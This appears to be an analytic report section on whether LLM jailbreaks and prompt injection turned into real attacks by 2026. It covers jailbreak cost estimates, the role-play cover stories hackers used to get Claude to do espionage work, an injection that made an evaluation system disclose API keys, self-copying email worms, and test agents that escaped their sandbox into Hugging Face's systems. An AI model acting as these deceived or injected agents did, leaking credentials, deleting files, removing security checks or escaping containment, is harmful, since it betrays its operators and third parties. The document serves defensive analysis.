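Vetting users is one way to ease this trade-off. Security teams often have to prove that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it, which attackers also do. A filter that checks only the text has trouble telling the two groups apart, so OpenAI checks who is asking. Astra completed 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks in its normal configuration and 92% for approved organizations in OpenAI's access program for defenders. Vetting helps defenders who can get approval, but it adds the risk that somebody will steal or misuse an approved account.

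### Where protection remains thin

None of these improvements extends to all leading models. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four of them, combining known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts and estimating what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

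GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's jailbreak attempts in the same month that OpenAI reported the UK institute's success against it. The results are compatible because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, while the institute used experts with inside information. FAR.AI's figures also measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, and if the finder posts it online, others can use it for free until the developer notices.

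The AI Security Institute had found the same unevenness in 2025. Some new systems fell to basic public jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. It attributed the difference mostly to how much effort companies had put into defenses. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, which fit Wei and colleagues' prediction that more capable models would not reliably be harder to jailbreak. A more capable model could even be easier to attack if it could process a language that its filter could not.

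Protection also varies by subject within a single system. Some filters are built for one kind of harm, most often biological weapons, and don't block other dangerous requests. Hacking requests are harder to block, and one reason is that more of them are harmless. In OpenAI's deliberately hard tests, the GPT-5.6 filters caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of dangerous hacking cases. The institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

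Open models are the hardest to protect. Users can strip out the safety training and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls. Researchers have had some early success removing dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it, but the institute was unsure how well this would work in practice.

For this reason, the institute values strong guardrails on closed models mainly because they give defenders time to prepare for an ability before it becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It cited outside estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones.

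## Whether jailbreaks led to real attacks

Expert testers could still jailbreak leading models in 2026, but Burgess's sources had predicted crime, so their forecast has to be judged by what criminals did. For each case, it helps to ask whether the attack harmed anyone outside a laboratory, whether it depended on manipulating a model, and whether the attacker could have used a model without guardrails instead. The last question comes from Narayanan and colleagues, who thought that people serious about doing harm would find such a model.

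Most of the evidence about misuse by users comes from the companies that run the models, because they can read the conversations. But each company sees only its own systems and reports only the attackers it catches.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

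The hackers chose the targets. Claude then searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The hackers stepped in mainly to approve each new stage. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take. Anthropic estimated from the pattern of activity that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

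Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, and wrote that "the key was role-play". The hackers played the roles themselves, whereas in the role-play jailbreaks of 2023 the model played a character without rules. The hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were using Claude for defensive tests, and presented each task as routine. A false story like this is harder to guard against than DAN, because real security firms ask for the same work.

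If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaign did real harm. The hackers took account details and internal data, and they seem to have passed their access on to other teams. But Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that another security team could have checked. AI CERTs, a certification company, reported that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, because it presented Claude as powerful and argued that defenders need it. But a company that sells itself on safety would be reluctant to admit that its product helped spies get into government agencies, so the intrusions are fairly credible. The 80 to 90% figure is less credible because only Anthropic could see the data behind it.

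The hackers probably needed to deceive Claude to use it this way. Anthropic wrote that they "had to convince" Claude, but did not report whether it refused the same tasks without the cover story. Adversa had made that comparison for Bing in 2023. It is much less clear that the espionage itself depended on the deception. The group was well funded and worked mostly with standard, freely available security tools, and spies were breaking into networks like these long before chatbots existed. Using Claude let the group work faster and on many targets at once with few people.

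The objection about substitutes is strongest when the attacker is a state, which can afford to run an open model where no company can watch or ban it. Open models were then some months behind closed ones, so the group could probably have run a slower and clumsier campaign without Claude. Instead it used Claude, which it had to deceive and could lose access to. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, over about ten days. Claude must have been enough of an improvement to be worth that risk, or else the group didn't expect to be caught.

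### Break-ins and propaganda in 2026

The harm is plainer in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one platform for managing political campaigns, then built a dark-web search service where anyone could look up people linked to a particular movement.

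Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to press for a ransom. Russian-speaking spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

The complaint about verification came up again, with The National (2026) quoting an X user who said Anthropic was publishing "more stuff that cannot be verified". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* and similar press accounts did not settle the matter, since they mostly relayed the company's own figures. This time Anthropic also published technical traces for several of the groups and pointed to a Microsoft report from July on how the Russian-speaking group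 reached guests through hotel Wi-Fi. The Microsoft report is outside evidence of the intrusions, but not of Claude's part in them.

Anthropic wrote much less about deceiving the model than it had in 2025. Its accounts of the break-ins describe at length what the attackers had Claude do, but hardly explain how they got it to cooperate. One propaganda case is more informative. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to help run a radio station, including scoring the staff's articles on how well they served the station's politics. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator relabeled it in neutral terms and carried on. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator fell back on a version with anonymous sources, so the refusal made some difference.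 Neither exchange needed the elaborate prompts that hobbyists traded in 2023.

Many of these attackers put a good deal of effort into getting access to the model at somebody else's expense, which is a separate task from jailbreaking. For a month, the activist used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service and charge it to the key owner's account. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from their victims and switched their attacks over to them. Stolen keys also make an attacker's activity look like the owner's, and brokers now trade them.

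This trade is evidence about whether open models can substitute for closed ones. Open models are free, yet these groups went to the trouble of stealing access to closed ones, presumably because they found the closed models better. But they did not need the strongest models. Anthropic found none of these attacks on Fable and Mythos, its strongest, and credited the safeguards. The attackers may also have been satisfied with the older Claude models, in which case the safeguards deserve less credit. Open models, the substitute that Narayanan and colleagues had in mind, also keep improving. If they are less than a year behind, some should by late 2026 match the Claude models that attackers were using in December 2025.

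Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates the dangerous attackers from the rest, and that the difference is now their ability to coordinate AI systems, which a jailbreak alone doesn't provide.

### Attacks on other people's systems

In all the cases so far, the attackers manipulated a model that was working for them. Prompt injection makes someone else's system act against its owner's interests, and the clearest recent case with a real victim is also in Anthropic's 2026 report. A Russian-speaking criminal group had been stealing data from hotel-booking and financial companies, and in one case hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The group then moved on to the AI industry, where it planted instructions in an automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations.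 The system disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's working API keys for several AI providers.

The group used the stolen keys to keep attacking the vendor while also attacking others. It later used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It was trying to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed.

The answers are much clearer in this case than in the espionage campaign. The criminals got the vendor's keys by manipulating the system, and they ran attacks on its accounts. An unrestricted model of their own would not have helped, because it would not have held the vendor's credentials. Narayanan's hidden line about cows worked on a similar principle in 2023, but it could only alter a biography.

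The case also fits Polyakov's argument that the damage depends on what a business entrusts to its model. The same instructions would have achieved very little if the evaluation system had held no working keys. Anthropic is the only source for the account, and it did not name the vendor, explain how the instructions got in, or say how many of the thirty companies lost anything. It did report that several other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services that pass their customers' requests on to AI models.

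Other examples from 2026 fail one of the three questions. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce, which lets businesses use agents to handle customer records. An attacker could have entered text in a sales inquiry form that made the agent leak customer data, without any employee clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed the flaws by the time the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed them on 24 September, and Cross reports no theft.

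Cross also describes an intrusion that did reach real systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from their test environment through an unknown software flaw. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and were active there for about four and a half days. Nobody had jailbroken the agents or fed them hidden instructions, so better protection against the kind of tricks debated in 2023 would not have prevented the intrusion.

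### The worm that commentators feared

Adversa's April 2023 news digest included worms among the dangers. A prompt-injection worm would be a message that gets an AI assistant to do something harmful and pass the message on, so that the next person's assistant does the same.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed in a laboratory that a malicious email could spread between AI email assistants. They named their worm Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm. It targeted assistants that store incoming messages and look up the relevant ones when drafting a reply. If the assistant retrieved the malicious email, the model wrote private information from other messages into its draft, along with a copy of the attack. Once the reply was sent, the recipient's assistant stored it and could repeat the process.

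Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* reproduces the original summary of the research, which lists tests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Pro and LLaVA. In another version, the researchers hid the instruction in an image, and the assistant forwarded the message to more people. An attacker could use that to spread spam or propaganda.

Ben Nassi, one of the three researchers, returned to the experiment in a February 2026 essay with the security writer Bruce Schneier and two others. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that "prompt injection" is too simple a name for attacks that now unfold in up to seven stages, as conventional malware does. Injection gets the attacker's text into the system, and jailbreaking, which Morris II did through role-play, comes next. In this account, jailbreaks can help attackers steal other people's data, which is a better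 reason to worry about them than a chatbot explaining hotwiring to someone who asked.

The same essay gives a reason for calm, since it describes the worm's spread as "sublinear", far short of the accelerating growth of an epidemic. In the experiment, the infected emails went out only when a user sent them, a limit that would disappear with an assistant that sends email without asking. The essay also mentions agents that people have tricked into selling a car for a dollar or transferring cryptocurrency to an attacker, but it doesn't give enough detail to show who lost what.

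On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models were vulnerable to attacks of this kind. It had found the attacks in June with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI explained in July that GPT-Red sends a model a prompt, observes the response and tries again. In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email makes the assistant reply in Spanish and include the whole original message, so the reply carries the attack to the next reader. In two more harmful examples, an agent working on a spreadsheet deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file, and another agent removed a security check from a script that builds software.

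All of this happened in simulations. According to Cross, the published examples show a single agent copying the attack, not a chain of agents infecting one another, so they go less far than Morris II in that respect. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes OpenAI as saying it had explicitly given the attacker the goal of making the model repeat the injection. The experiments therefore show that such messages can be made to work on fairly recent models, but not how likely a criminal is to write one that spreads. Two of the three examples CBINEWS describes used a version of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The third ran through the workplace chat program Slack and succeeded against the larger GPT-5.5.

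OpenAI said it had seen no sign of these attacks outside its training and evaluation environments. It now includes self-copying among the goals it gives GPT-Red, so that future models will encounter such attacks during training.

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published in August 2026, the security writer Miessler offered a less comforting explanation for the lack of attacks. He suggested that attackers might already be compiling lists of email addresses and web forms but waiting until more people had connected agents to their messages, which he expected in late 2026 or early 2027. This is speculation, and it is hard to test because the absence of attacks counts in its favor. But he is right that a worm needs many connected assistants to spread. Few people had one in 2023 or 2024, so the lack of an outbreak in those years is weak evidence about the risk now.

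### Polyakov's forecast and the objection to it

Polyakov expected toy examples to turn into real crime as businesses adopted the models, and within three years criminals and spies were manipulating models in real attacks. He worried about attackers tricking a business's model into a bad decision, but most of the documented damage happened differently. The spies and extortionists mostly used models as cheap, round-the-clock labor for their own operations. The thefts of API keys match his forecast best.

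Adversa's other prediction, that such attacks would be extremely hard to detect and prevent, has proved partly right. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign because the hackers kept at it for so long, but by then they had broken into several organizations. Stolen keys make detection harder because the attacker looks like a paying customer. Nobody knows how many attackers have gone unnoticed, since developers can report only the ones they notice.

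Narayanan and colleagues wanted society to protect the likely targets instead of counting on guardrails, and much of Anthropic's evidence supports them. None of the break-ins in its 2026 report depended on a new kind of attack. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and devices that were missing security updates. Defenses against these methods work whichever model the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

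The objection is weaker when applied to the cost of attacks. Anthropic argues that AI lowers this cost so much that criminals can target victims who were not previously worth the effort. Small organizations can then no longer rely on being too unimportant to attack, and they are the least able to afford better security.

All of this concerns attackers who use a model to do their own work. Narayanan and colleagues had exempted assistants with access to private data from their objection, and the theft of the AI vendor's keys supports that exception. The most important defense in that case was limiting which credentials the system could reach, which the vendor controlled.
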